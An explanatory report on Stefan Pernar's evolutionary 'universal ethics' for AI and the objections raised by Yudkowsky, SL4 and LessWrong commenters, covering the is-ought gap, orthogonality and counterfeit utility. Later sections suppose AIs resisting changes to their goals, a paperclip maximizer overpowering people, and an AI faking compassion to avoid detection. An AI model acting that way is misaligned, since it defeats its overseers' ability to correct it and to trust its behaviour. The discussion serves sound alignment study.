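# Objections by Eliezer Yudkowsky and SL4 members to Stefan Pernar's universal ethics

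## Pernar's argument and where it was debated

From about 2007, Stefan Pernar argued that natural selection determines what is good, and that a sufficiently rational AI would therefore arrive at a universal ethics. Eliezer Yudkowsky and other members of SL4, a mailing list on advanced AI and its consequences, disagreed. Much of the dispute came up again in November 2009 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky had started earlier that year. The practical question was whether the builders of a very capable AI have to give it good values on purpose, or whether it would find them by reasoning well enough.

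Yudkowsky founded the SL4 mailing list, which was most active in the 2000s. The name stands for "shock level four", the highest level on Yudkowsky's scale of how strange a future a person can discuss without alarm. One of the list's main subjects was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed so that its effects on humanity are good. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) describes the design such a system would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's.

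That left the question of what goal to give the AI. In May 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, in which the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on that. Nobody would have to write down the correct ethics in advance, because the AI would derive it from human beings. Pernar thought it was possible to write down the correct ethics.

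### The paper

In *Benevolence*, Pernar derives a definition of goodness from natural selection and then tries to turn it into a goal for an AI. The byline lists him as director of the corporate security office at Siemens in China and gives a Beijing address. The paper is undated, but its newest reference is from 2006, so it was finished no earlier than that. The surviving copy was attached to a message on the AGI (artificial general intelligence) mailing list, which was separate from SL4 but shared some of its readers. For instance, Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied to Yudkowsky on both lists.

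Pernar starts from a political problem. Someone will probably build a self-improving general AI this century, and everyone would like it to improve their own condition. But people who share a world disagree about what counts as improvement, and quarrels over how to live and who gets what have already caused many wars. An AI that served one party's idea of the good would be a weapon in those quarrels, so Pernar wants a definition of benevolence that could rank above all of the AI's other goals, as what Pernar calls a "super goal".

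Pernar's argument starts from the slogan "good is what is left". Food tastes good, Pernar argues, although nothing in food is good in itself. People who did not enjoy overeating when they had the chance starved in the winter after a bad harvest and left no descendants, so the remaining population enjoys eating. On this account, "good" is our name for how the traits that persisted feel from the inside, not a quality that selection picked out. So far this is a fairly ordinary evolutionary explanation of a preference. Pernar then extends it to morality and economics, and treats it as a definition of goodness as well as an explanation of why people call things good. This raises the problem of the is-ought gap, Hume's point that no statement of fact alone implies what anyone should do.

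To extend the principle from appetites to ideas, Pernar borrows from Valentin Turchin's *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977), which describes evolution as a series of metasystem transitions. In each transition, independent components come together and a new level of control over them emerges. Single cells became multicellular organisms this way, and Turchin applies the same pattern to the mind. Pernar keeps the lower half of Turchin's sequence and reworks the upper half.

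| Level | Turchin | Pernar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Movement controls position | Same |
| 1 | Simple reflex controls movement | Same |
| 2 | Complex reflex controls simple reflex | Same |
| 3 | Associative learning controls reflex | Same |
| 4 | Human thinking controls associative learning | Imagination controls associative learning |
| 5 | Culture controls human thinking | Human thinking controls imagination |
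| 6 | | Beliefs control human thinking |
| 7 | | Charisma and science control beliefs |

Pernar gives reasons for most of the changes. Associative learning lets an animal acquire new reflexes within its lifetime, whereas earlier creatures depended on beneficial mutations. A single jump from there to human thought looks implausible, so Pernar inserts imagination, which lets an animal learn a skill away from the situation that calls for it. Turchin's remarks on play supply the mechanism. Pernar replaces "culture" with "beliefs" because culture is only part of what governs a person's thinking, alongside scientific knowledge, private ideologies, biases and misunderstandings. Pernar offers no argument for putting charisma and science at the top, but this matters less because the rest of the paper needs only level 6, the claim that beliefs steer thinking and that selection can act on them.

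Pernar argues that the content of beliefs is more or less random. People in other centuries and places have believed almost anything, and each of us would hold different beliefs if raised differently. He concludes that evolution gave humans the capacity to hold beliefs without fixing which ones, and that selection then removes the unfit beliefs, so our notions of virtue and vice are those that have not yet died out.

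Pernar accepts that, because of the "yet", nobody can tell in advance which surviving beliefs are fit. Humans may not be fitter than cockroaches. If we destroy ourselves in a nuclear war, a neocortex and opposable thumbs will have been a worse combination than a high tolerance for radiation. Any claim that one belief is better than another "is speculation" until selection has acted. So the paper's definition of goodness, by its own account, gives very little guidance to anyone who has to make a choice now.

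### The warning about runaway fitness

Pernar next argues that a self-improving AI would have to pursue ever higher fitness, because otherwise a rival that did so would eventually replace or marginalize it. If good means fit, an AI told to "do good" may read the instruction as "increase fitness". Pernar warns that this could lead to a runaway conversion of all available matter and energy into computing hardware for the sake of the AI's own fitness. An AI told to "do good toward humanity" could try to make humanity fitter, and turn the solar system into computing hardware to protect us from hypothetical alien AIs.

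Most of Pernar's critics could have agreed with this passage. It describes a capable system that causes a disaster by following a well-meant instruction. As a remedy, Pernar proposes that the designers word instructions carefully. Nothing in the paper suggests that the AI would notice the mistake and correct it by itself.

Pernar settles on the wording "good is what is human", or, at greater length, that individual humans should be treated as if they were maximally fit. The idea seems to be that an AI has no reason to rebuild the solar system to increase fitness it must already regard as maximal.

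To explain what such an AI would do, Pernar divides the history of the universe into four phases. In the first, physics and chemistry run until a molecule first copies itself. In the second, living things adapt passively until some of them begin to move. In the third, which is long, animals act on and react to their surroundings with growing skill. The fourth begins with human thought, and in it people change their surroundings with tools. Pernar places suffering in the third phase, when animals acquired an increasingly detailed model of their own best state (fed, safe, reproducing). This model was encoded in their genes and later also in their memes, the units of learned culture. An animal feels joy when it is near that state. Suffering is a warning that it has left that state, and arises because a similar condition reduced some ancestor's chance of passing on its genes.

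The model can be wrong, however. A living child is evidence that its parents were fit, but not that the child is, because every genome is a best guess about an environment that may have changed. The guardian AI would remove this guesswork by reading all of a person's genes and memes and building an environment that suited every one of them. Selection could no longer act on that person, who would remain permanently in bliss at the center of their own model of the best state.

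### Growth, and the final goal

Pernar does not leave it there, because a being under no selection pressure cannot become fitter, and a person who knew this would mind. Being kept from growing is thus the one form of suffering the plan cannot remove. The AI could in principle fake it and give people an illusion of growth, but Pernar rules that out as an interference with the self that would violate the person's coherent extrapolated volition. (Yudkowsky had framed the idea for humanity as a whole; Pernar applies it to one person at a time.)

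Pernar argues that if some suffering is unavoidable, it may as well be useful, and draws on *The Hidden Pattern* (2006), in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel equates growth with an increase in the complexity of patterns. Goertzel's definition doesn't specify which way one should grow, so Pernar adds that growth should be toward fitness. There are two proposals for how much suffering this growth may involve. Under the milder one, the AI permits exactly as much suffering as the ban on growth would have caused, so the person suffers as much as in permanent bliss but also gets some growth. Under the other, the AI may permit any amount of suffering as long as it compensates the person with at least as much reward.

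At the end, the AI gradually restores the pressures it had suspended, until natural selection acts on the person at full strength. By then the guardian AI will have spent far more effort on its own fitness than any human could, and will be the fittest thing the person knows of. Since both want more fitness, the person will want to merge with it. Pernar concedes that this sounds unappealing to humans, and suggests making growth optional, in line with Goertzel's principle of voluntary, joyous growth. Pernar also compares the merger to Buddhism, in which the highest attainment is an end of suffering that is also an end of the self.

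The paper closes with a goal in three parts, all of them instructions to the AI:

- "Minimize all involuntary human suffering."
- Where suffering is unavoidable, direct it towards growth.
- Where people suffer voluntarily and grow by it, repay them with at least as much joy.

Pernar defines suffering as a person's felt movement away from the best state in their own inherited model, and joy as felt movement toward it. He defines growth as an absolute increase in the person's fitness.

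Pernar's three-part goal is more humane than the argument leading to it suggests, but it does not fit well with the earlier parts of the paper. An AI that must steer suffering toward growth needs to know what would make a person fitter, and Pernar has already said that such judgments are speculation until selection has taken place. The goal also does not limit the AI's pursuit of its own fitness. That pursuit was supposed to cause the runaway conversion of matter, and the merger at the end depends on the guardian having continued it. Pernar may have meant the goal to override this pursuit. If so, an AI bound by the goal would be at a disadvantage against one that was not, and by Pernar's own reasoning the second would replace the first.

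### From fitness to compassion

By November 2009 Pernar was defending a different thesis on LessWrong, that compassion is a universal rational moral value. Pernar meant that any sufficiently rational mind will recognize it as one. The word "compassion" does not occur in the paper. In Pernar's view, humans who lack compassion were not a counterexample because they were less rational or less fit, much as the existence of blind people does not show that sight is useless.

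Pernar still relied on the old definition, telling the forum that whatever increases fitness is good and that anything else is unfit for existence. But Pernar now also claimed that fitness requires compassion, arguing that it is a condition of our existence and that anyone who fails to live by it is less likely to last, especially in the very long run. As evidence, Pernar cited religion. Compassion became central to the traditions that followed from Zoroaster, the Buddha, Lao Zi and Jesus, who lived far apart in place and culture. Pernar also appealed to multilevel selection (natural selection acting between groups as well as between the individuals within them).

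Pernar extended this to AI with a short derivation, which he described as brief to the point of libel. Existing is preferable to not existing. If that preference is to be a rule for everyone, as Kant required of moral rules, it has to cover other beings' existence as well as one's own. The result is the goal "ensure continued co-existence", which Pernar called the only utility function that does not end in the destruction of whoever pursues it. A utility function is the rule an agent uses to rank outcomes and so choose what to do. He argued that if designers gave an AI a different, uncompassionate utility function, the AI would suspect it of being counterfeit utility and reinterpret it. Counterfeit utility is Steve Omohundro's term for a high utility reading obtained without achieving what the utility function is about.

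This nearly reverses the paper, in which an AI that understood goodness as fitness might consume the solar system, and its designers had to find words to prevent that. In 2009 Pernar wrote that unfriendly AI "will not be a problem", because the AI would repair a bad goal by itself. He had also dropped his caution about which beliefs are fit. In the paper, he says of every belief only that it has not died out so far, and this would apply to compassion too.

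Pernar's own account of the change gives few details. In the 2009 exchange, Pernar mentioned spending two years writing a book, *Jame5*, before the first insight came, and about two more refining that insight, which dates it to around 2007. Pernar also reported predicting that compassion would turn up independently in many cultures, starting to look for it in late 2007, and finding it a year later in Karen Armstrong's history of religion, *The Great Transformation*. The paper is undated but probably comes from near the start of this period.

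### The record of the debate

Pernar's SL4 messages and the replies to them have not been found, though they may still exist. This report therefore lacks the titles, dates, participants and endings of those threads, and its account of the objections relies on Pernar's paper and on what people wrote on LessWrong in 2009. A mirror of the SL4 archive still serves individual messages, including two on related subjects that do not mention Pernar. In *Re: Morality simulator*, from November 2007, BillK (2007) joined a discussion of whether a computer model could teach anyone about morality. Yudkowsky had said that anything much beyond tit-for-tat would be too hard to simulate without general intelligence, and BillK replied with a news report about an experiment on cooperation in simple games. Seven months later, in *Re: Evolutionary Explanation*, Freeman (2008) discussed what it means to put a restriction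 on an AI's goal.

The LessWrong exchange was long and not very orderly. Pernar acknowledged that his case was spread over more than twenty blog posts, and most readers met it through a two-premise summary that someone had quoted from one of them: compassion is a universal value, and AIs avoid counterfeit utility. The commenter Adelene Dawner denied the first premise outright. Robin, CronDAS, wedrifid, Jack and Tim Tyler also took part, and Tyler was partly on Pernar's side. Yudkowsky addressed most of his questions in the thread to Tyler. Pernar joined that conversation by answering Yudkowsky's question about what Tyler meant by "morality".

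Pernar also discussed the theory in a third venue, Kaj Sotala's LiveJournal, where Sotala concluded that the argument holds only where many AIs interact over a long period. Someone on LessWrong quoted this restriction as Pernar's own admission, and Pernar pointed out that the words were Sotala's. The misattribution makes Pernar's claim look more modest than it was.

Readers voted many of Pernar's comments down, and Pernar objected that they did so because they had failed to understand the comments, when they should first have found an error of logic or fact. Pernar expected more from a site dedicated to rationality. One commenter answered that most people there thought there were no moral facts of the kind Pernar needed, and that they had reasons for this view, though it might look like a reflex from outside. Another said that people vote for what they want to see at the top of the page,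 which is not just a matter of who is right. Pernar later complained about one-word replies and asked where the logical fallacy was. The reply was that there might not be one, but that readers did not accept the first premise, which was enough to set the argument aside.

Tyler took part of the discussion to the site's open thread, a page for topics without their own post. The disagreement there was narrower. Tyler agreed that nature favors some moralities over others, but had a different formula for the favored ones, derived from a principle about entropy. Tyler also allowed that a superintelligence might depart from this formula, at least for a time. Pernar replied with the formula about continued co-existence, and later pasted the same passage into the original thread.

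None of this produced agreement. Robin conceded the most to Pernar, granting that the evolution of social animals probably produces something like morality. Pernar took this as a sign that Robin was coming around. Robin answered that it was more "stumbling upon points of agreement", and still rejected the inference from social animals to arbitrary rational minds. When asked for the assumptions behind the proof, Pernar gave the short derivation from existence to co-existence. The questioner found the first two steps implausible. Pernar was surprised that anyone could fail to see them, and said that putting the whole theory into a single text would take another year or two of reading.

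## The is-ought objection

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality describe how things are and then, without explanation, start telling people how they ought to behave. Philosophers usually take this as a point about logic. "The river is rising" does not imply "you should leave" unless we add a premise about value, such as that drowning is bad or that you want to stay alive.

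The is-ought objection is a weaker claim than people sometimes think. Facts can still matter a great deal in ethics, and someone may be able to justify the missing premise. When a critic accused a philosopher of deriving an "ought" from an "is", the philosopher replied on the blog Rationally Speaking (2010) that Hume may never have thought the connection impossible. But anyone who argues from evolution to ethics has to bring in a premise about value somewhere, and a critic may ask for reasons to believe it.

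### Where the value comes in

Pernar's paper does not lay out its inference line by line, but it amounts to something like this:

1. Some traits and beliefs survive, and others die out.
2. Whatever survives is fit.
3. Whatever is fit is good.
4. So we should pursue fitness.

Premise 1 is an observation. Premise 2 is close to a definition, because Pernar's evidence that the surviving traits were fitter is that they survived. Only premise 3 introduces value, and we can read it in two ways.

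If premise 3 only defines how Pernar uses the word "good", nobody can object to it, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone could agree that a successful parasite is "good" in this sense and see no reason to help it. If premise 3 means that fit things are worth pursuing, the conclusion does follow, but the critics doubt this premise, and premises 1 and 2 don't support it. Pernar also writes that natural selection did not decide what is good and what is bad, "but merely what is left", which favors the critics.

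Yudkowsky had dealt with a similar problem in a 2008 dialogue, *Is Morality Given?*. One speaker, Subhan, asks how a morality that is simply given to us differs from a stone tablet bearing the unjustified command "Thou Shalt Murder". Subhan also raises the old question of why anyone should follow God's commands. If the reason is that God knows what is moral, then morality is independent of God. The same question applies to evolution. If selection tends to preserve good things, we still need to explain what makes them good. If they are good only because selection preserved them, premise 3 is as unjustified as the command on the tablet.

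The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates descriptive evolutionary ethics, which explains how people came to have morals, from prescriptive evolutionary ethics, which seeks moral guidance in evolution. Pernar's explanation of why food tastes good is descriptive, so a reader can fully accept it and still reject the prescriptive instruction to pursue fitness.

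### Yudkowsky's questions to Tyler

The SL4 messages are missing, so the known version of this objection comes from LessWrong in November 2009. After Pernar complained about downvotes, a commenter told him that most readers there were moral anti-realists (people who deny that there are moral facts independent of what anyone values) and explained why they rejected universal values. By "rationality" they meant only methods for forming accurate beliefs and achieving one's goals, whatever those are. The commenter argued that physics describes the universe at its most basic level without reference to morality, and that accidents of evolution and culture seem to explain our moral feelings completely, so claims about a universal morality are almost certainly false. Game theory might give agents a reason to adopt the same strategy under certain conditions, but the commenter did not count that as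 a universal value.

Tim Tyler thought the point about physics was irrelevant, since convection and the branching patterns of drainage are not mentioned in physics either, yet turn up everywhere. Tyler took "universal values" to mean the values on which the universe will converge once living things have filled most of it, and proposed testing for them with a thought experiment in which history is rerun many times. The relativists would be right if each run produced a radically different morality, and the objectivists if the runs kept producing similar ones. Tyler expected to find a good deal of truth in the objectivist position, with some role for chance.

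Yudkowsky put the is-ought objection to Tyler, and Pernar joined in later. Yudkowsky asked why we should care about this "mere physical fact" and what it has to do with whether "should" is objective. Someone asked where Tyler had said that we should care. The answer was that if the fact had nothing to do with "shouldness", it could not settle whether moral objectivism was true.

Tyler replied that if there is a universal moral attractor, a set of values toward which civilizations tend, then either our civilization is heading toward it or another civilization heading there will destroy or absorb us. He added that our morals might turn out to be an early harmful mutation. Yudkowsky then supposed a universe in which nearly every species except ours prefers permanent bliss, with AIs to look after it until the end. He asked why anyone should learn anything about morality from this fact, and why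 not just call it "a sad but true attractor" in the psychology of most aliens.

Tyler answered that it would be a fact about morality in that universe, if morality means values or the study of them, and that Yudkowsky could call it something else if he preferred. Yudkowsky said that morality in this sense obviously had nothing to do with the function he tries to compute when he works out what he should do. Tyler replied that this function was also a type of moral system.

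By this point they were mostly discussing different questions, with Tyler asking which values spread and Yudkowsky asking what to do. The philosopher Sharon Street defines realism about value as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Even if every species came to share the same values, those values would still be attitudes, so Tyler could be right about the thought experiment without establishing realism in Street's sense.

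Pernar's claim is stronger. A belief's fitness doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of it, so if goodness is fitness, there are truths about goodness that nobody's attitudes could change. This makes the bliss example harder for Pernar than for Tyler. If the blissful species last, their way of life is good by Pernar's definition, although Pernar's paper had rejected permanent bliss for humans because it would stop them from growing. Pernar could reply that such species would not last, but it is odd for a definition of goodness to depend on a prediction about aliens.

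### Pernar's answers

When Yudkowsky asked what "morality" meant, Pernar gave the old definition of good as fitness and supported it with a passage from Turchin. According to Turchin, the basic law of evolution prescribes nothing definite but prohibits some things, and ethical teachings that contradict it "will be erased from the memory of the world". Pernar told Yudkowsky that anyone who saw the implications of this would find that it had everything to do with what he should be doing.

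Turchin's passage is a prediction, and Yudkowsky could have accepted all of it without changing his mind. The word "prohibit" makes it sound like more than a prediction. When a law of nature prohibits something, it never happens, and nobody needs to be told to obey. The doomed teachings do exist for a while, so nature has not prohibited them in this sense, though holding them has harmful consequences. Whether to accept those consequences is a separate question, and people have often admired those who kept to a losing cause.

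CronDAS then asked why we should care what evolution "wants". Pernar replied, "you already do care", arguing that you would not be here if your ancestors had not enjoyed the right food, wanted the right mates and felt pain when cut. Wedrifid answered that CronDAS might not care "and I certainly don't", and that being glad to exist does not create loyalty to evolution. Pernar responded that people don't walk in front of trains because staying out of the way is a necessary condition of their continued existence. But people keep off the tracks because they are afraid or want to live. Selection may well explain why they have these feelings, but that doesn't mean they care about fitness.

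Robin was the one who brought up Hume by name. Even if every rational mind accepted a proof of universal ethics, Robin wrote, "Hume's guillotine" (a nickname for the gap) would cut the rope that connects the proof to their utility functions. Pernar answered that it takes "two very basic acts of will" to ignore Hume and get away with it: the desire to exist and the desire to be rational. This is Pernar's best answer, because it supplies the kind of premise that was missing. The argument then looks like this:

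1. Beings without compassion are less likely to last.
2. You want to last.
3. You want to be rational, and so to take the necessary means to your ends.
4. So you have a reason to be compassionate.

The logic is fine, but the argument now starts from a desire, so it gives a reason only to people who have that desire. Robin had also said that nothing compels us to change our utility function "save self-contradiction", and Pernar asked whether ignoring a condition of our own existence would not be self-contradictory. It would be self-contradictory for someone who wants to exist more than anything else, but a parent who dies to save a child also ignores a condition of existence, without any contradiction.

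### The step from one's own existence to everyone's

Pernar seems to have seen the difficulty, because the short derivation of "ensure continued co-existence" includes a step meant to address it. Extending the preference for existence to other beings was supposed to make it "prescriptive instead of merely descriptive". This step relies on Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to be a law for everyone. *Universal principles?* lists the imperative as a candidate for a timeless principle, next to the law that a thing is identical to itself.

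Applying this rule to "preserve yourself" gives something like "everyone is to preserve themselves". Each of us would then look after our own survival, and I would still have no duty to look after yours. To get that duty, Pernar has to add that your existence matters as much as mine. Many people believe this, but it is a moral premise, close to the compassion he set out to prove.

Kant would also have objected to Pernar's starting point. He distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply to you only if you want something, from categorical ones, which apply regardless of what you want. Pernar's derivation starts with a want, so its conclusion is hypothetical, however many people it includes.

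Robin objected that the derivation assumes any being will prefer existing to not existing and will want its maxims to be universal. Robin saw no reason to believe either assumption. The counterexample to both was a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would rather have its parts turned into paperclips than go on existing, and it would "steamroller over disagreement".

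Pernar replied that any being with a goal must exist long enough to achieve it, and that any being that aims at something objectively good must want its maxims to be universal. The first point is sound, but it makes existence useful only as a means, and a paperclip maximizer can give up its existence at the end. The second applies only to beings that already aim at the objectively good, and someone asked why a paperclip maximizer would.

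Another commenter argued that even believing in an objective morality would not be enough. Bob can know that the Earth is ellipsoidal without caring that Jenny thinks it is flat, and he could likewise know that compassion is good without caring what she believes. This example is less damaging than it looks, because Kant's test is whether you could accept a rule for everyone, including yourself. Bob could pass it without caring about Jenny's opinions.

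### What is left of the argument

Pernar can still claim that anyone who wants to last should be compassionate. Whether that is true depends on which beings do in fact last, but Hume's gap is no objection to it. Pernar sometimes seemed to claim only this. When Robin described Pernar's view as one on which an AI has to add compassion to its utility function, Pernar replied that compassion would instead "emerge as a sub goal". A subgoal serves some other goal, and an agent has no reason to keep it once it stops doing so. Nothing Pernar offered implies an unconditional duty of compassion that binds any rational mind whatever it wants.

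The conditional also applies to fewer people than it might seem, because Pernar expected the penalty mainly in the very long run. The penalty matters to someone who wants humanity to exist in a million years, but someone who cares about no generation after their grandchildren's could consistently ignore it.

A moral naturalist, who thinks that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, could offer Pernar a better defense of the original definition. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, because nobody could have worked it out from the meaning of the word "water". Goodness might likewise turn out to be fitness, even though the two words differ in meaning and we can't deduce one from the other. Premise 3 would then be a hypothesis, and we would judge it by how well it accounts for what people recognize as good. This answers the charge of a logical mistake, but the hypothesis is still open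 to counterexamples, such as Yudkowsky's blissful aliens and CronDAS's world overrun by self-replicating nanobots.

Other naturalists have picked properties that are easier to defend. The philosopher at Rationally Speaking counts something as moral if it increases human welfare and flourishing. This is also a definition, but most people already care about welfare, so few will ask why they should. *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, a 2009 dissertation that defends a prescriptive evolutionary ethics, explicitly states the premise it needs. It interprets Aristotle, Kant and Mill as crossing the is-ought gap in the same way, by identifying something that is in fact of intrinsic value to every human being and using it as the premise for their prescriptions.

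Pernar could do the same, though probably not with fitness, which few people value for its own sake. The paper's account of joy and suffering offers a better candidate. If we grant that suffering is bad for whoever experiences it, we have most of the case for minimizing involuntary suffering, the paper's closing goal, without needing its definition of goodness. But a premise about what every human values does not apply to an AI, and Pernar wanted a value that any sufficiently rational mind would recognize.

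Whether an "ought" can be derived from an "is" doesn't determine how AIs will behave. Pernar predicted that a sufficiently advanced AI would be compassionate. That could come true, and the AI's builders would then be safe, even if there were no duty of compassion. An AI might also ignore such a duty even if a philosopher proved that it existed.

Joshua Fox addressed the question of behavior in a talk on why superintelligence does not imply benevolence. *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports that Fox distinguished instrumental from axiomatic benevolence and argued that a superintelligence need not have either. Instrumental benevolence comes from other agents' ability to monitor, punish and reward. Pernar's conditional argument is roughly of this kind, with natural selection as the punishment. Fox raised the practical doubt that we may be unable to monitor or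 punish a superintelligence. Pernar could answer that selection would do it for us. Whether it would depends on how AIs compete, and Hume's gap has no bearing on that.

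## The objection that intelligence does not fix values

In 2009 Pernar expected an AI's own reasoning to make it compassionate. The short blog post that someone quoted on LessWrong draws this conclusion from two premises:

1. Compassion is a universal value.
2. AIs have a basic drive to avoid counterfeit utility.
3. So a transhuman AI (one more intelligent than any human) would recognize any utility function that contradicts compassion as counterfeit, and would dismiss it.

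If Pernar is right, it hardly matters what goal the builders choose. A company could tell its AI to maximize profits no matter who was harmed, and a sufficiently intelligent AI would refuse to treat that as its real goal. The critics thought an AI could keep maximizing profits however intelligent it was.

### Compassion among humans

Pernar thought there was every reason to believe the first premise. Robin replied that it needed some evidence, because plenty of things that seem obvious are untrue. Adelene Dawner said that compassion is not universal among possible minds, human minds, or even the human minds that ordinary people can understand. Pernar suspected that people were calling the premise false without analyzing it.

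Pernar told Dawner that this was beside the point because his claim was only about "sufficiently rational" minds. He said people without compassion fall short of that standard, much as blind people lack sight. His example was antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis for people who persistently disregard the rights of others, and he stressed the word "disorder".

One commenter doubted that the condition is a disadvantage everywhere. A Stone Age psychiatrist might have seen it as a gift for fighting other tribes and rising within one's own. The commenter also brought up Thrasymachus, who argues for injustice in Plato's *Republic*. His argument raises the question of how a just man could do better than an unjust one, who can act justly or unjustly depending on which pays.

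The same commenter then parodied the phrase "sufficiently rational" by claiming that any sufficiently rational mind will recognize Islam as the one true religion. In the parody, the many humans who are not Muslims are simply not rational enough, and Muslim psychiatrists could diagnose them with "Unbeliever Disorder". The commenter added that some people are born unbelievers, but that believers still have a tremendous advantage in the afterlife. A follower of any other creed could make the same argument, so it doesn't support any particular creed.

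The parody works because Pernar gives no test of rationality that is separate from compassion. We can check that sight is useful without assuming it, because sighted people avoid holes in the road and most blind people would agree that seeing the hole would have helped them. But a successful con artist may be getting everything they want without compassion. If rationality means forming accurate beliefs and achieving one's goals, the con artist may be very rational, which would make them a counterexample to Pernar's claim. If rationality includes compassion by definition, the claim is true but we learn nothing about AI from it, because the builders of a very capable system might never make it "rational" in that sense.

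Humans are limited evidence for or against this objection. The morals of great scientists and mathematicians have varied widely, which suggests that intelligence doesn't determine values in humans. Pernar could reply that no human has been rational enough yet. Humans also share a brain design and an evolutionary history that an AI would lack, so even if every intelligent human were kind, we could not assume the same of machines.

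### Minds that would not be persuaded

Yudkowsky once believed something similar to Pernar's conclusion. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls thinking that the Singularity, the arrival of intelligence greater than ours, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Even after he took up the problem of Friendly AI, he did not feel that failure could really happen.

By 2008 Yudkowsky had changed his mind, and that June he made a general case against this kind of optimism in the essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*. There are about two to the trillionth power possible minds that can be fully specified in a trillion bits or fewer. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, so however convincing an argument seems to us, we should expect that some possible mind rejects it. A mind is also a physical process, so if one machine outputs "yes" on hearing an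 argument, an engineer could in principle build another that does the same things up to the last step and then outputs "no".

Robin likewise told Pernar in 2009 that no argument persuades every possible mind. Pernar agreed and narrowed his claim to self-improving AIs that people build on purpose.

This was a reasonable concession, because the counting argument alone doesn't refute Pernar. His claim is about rational minds, and many of the minds in that argument reason too poorly to be counterexamples. The critics needed an example of a mind that reasons extremely well and still lacks compassion.

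Yudkowsky and the SL4 members used the paperclip maximizer as a counterexample to the idea that intelligence determines values. This hypothetical machine predicts how many paperclips each of its possible actions would produce, then takes the action with the highest number. With enough computing power and knowledge of the world, it could turn the planet into a paperclip factory and defeat anyone who tried to stop it. It would be just as dangerous if someone objected to calling it intelligent. Its builders could have it count grains of sand instead of paperclips without changing how it predicts or plans.

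Pernar's narrower claim does not rule out this machine. A manufacturer might build it on purpose, and it would have a reason to improve itself, since a better planner makes more paperclips.

Pernar might answer that the machine would eventually look at its goal and find it absurd. Yudkowsky had argued against this intuition in *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008). He wrote that "the program is the AI", whereas people tend to imagine a little ghost inside the computer that reads the program's instructions and decides whether it likes them. For an AI to review its goals and reject the cruel ones, someone has to build the part that does the reviewing, including the standard it uses. Yudkowsky adds that this is so "at least at boot time", and Pernar was talking about what happens later, after much self-improvement. But the AI makes each improvement using the standards it has at that point, so self-improvement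 alone does not explain where compassion would come from.

The later name for the critics' position is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Caplan (2016), an economist, quotes a version by Yudkowsky with four parts:

- Intelligence can serve any compact goal (roughly, any goal with a short description).
- Means-end reasoning can find the means to whatever end one freely chooses.
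- AIs are not automatically nice.
- Moral internalism is false.

Moral internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least somewhat motivated to do it. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, found the other parts too full of jargon to judge, and assumed that all four meant roughly the same thing.

Pernar said that a rational mind would "recognize" compassion as a moral value, but recognizing it is not enough unless the AI also acts on it. Someone could accept moral internalism, the view that moral judgments motivate those who make them, and still expect ruthless AIs, because an AI that never makes moral judgments can't be motivated by them. If internalism is false, an AI might agree with Pernar's whole case for compassion without changing its behavior.

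A more complex goal than making paperclips would not necessarily be safer. In the talk that Cannon describes, Joshua Fox argued that an AI with a simple goal could use up the things that humans value. A complex goal could lead to any of many arrangements of the universe's atoms that would be bad for humans.

### What counts as counterfeit

Pernar took the second premise from Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, which argues that AIs with very different goals would share certain tendencies, such as protecting themselves and acquiring resources. According to the abstract on Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems (2007), almost all systems will protect their utility measurements from corruption and their utility functions from modification. Pernar's two-premise argument uses the claim about utility measurements but leaves out the claim about utility functions.

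Omohundro explains counterfeit utility with a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it wins. The machine keeps a count of its wins in memory and could raise the count by editing it. But as long as the machine correctly represents what winning is, it will predict that editing the count won't win any games. So it has no reason to edit the count, and good reason to stop anyone else from doing so.

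In this example the machine's own utility function determines what is counterfeit. Suppose the machine starts winning by keeping its opponents awake the night before a match. This is cruel, but the wins are real, so they are not counterfeit by the only standard the machine uses. Pernar needs a different standard, under which a utility function is counterfeit if it leaves out compassion. An AI would apply that standard only if it already cared about compassion, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

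Pernar left out the tendency of agents to protect their current values, which counts directly against his argument. Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would go to great lengths to prevent this, because its future self would destroy what it now values. A paperclip maximizer would have the same reason to resist someone trying to make it compassionate.

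Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI values only paperclips. It expects to make 1,000,000 of them if it keeps this goal, but 1,000 if it adopts compassion, because it would then leave people the metal, energy and land they need. The AI can judge the choice only by its current goal, so it declines to change. A compassionate version of the AI would approve of the change, but that version doesn't exist yet and can't affect the decision.

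Suppose, with the same numbers, that there is a probability *p* that others will destroy an AI without compassion before it makes any paperclips, while a compassionate AI is safe. Keeping the goal then yields an expected 1,000,000 × (1 − *p*) paperclips, which falls below 1,000 only when *p* is greater than 0.999. If the danger were that great, the AI would have a reason to adopt compassion, though faking compassion would serve its goal even better if it could avoid detection.

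Omohundro does allow for some exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. A utility function might refer to itself, or take up more memory than the agent can spare. An agent might also rewrite its goals to make its threats believable to rivals. Pernar could extend this last case to trust by arguing that an AI might make itself verifiably compassionate so that others would cooperate with it. But the AI would be doing this to serve its old goal, not because it had found that goal to be counterfeit.

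Pernar's inference works for one kind of AI. Suppose the builders give it the goal of doing whatever is truly good, and a list of rules as their best guess at what that is. If the AI learned that compassion is good and that the rules neglect it, it could score well on the rules without achieving its goal, so Omohundro's argument would give it a reason to set the rules aside. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a bit like this, since it gives the AI no fixed list to follow. But the builders of such an AI would have given it good values on purpose, and Pernar claimed they didn't need to.

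### Compassion as a subgoal

Pernar also said that compassion would emerge as a subgoal, in which case the AI would not need to replace its utility function. Some subgoals, such as staying in existence and gaining resources, are convergent, meaning that they are useful for many different final goals. If compassion were also convergent, AIs with many different goals might practice it.

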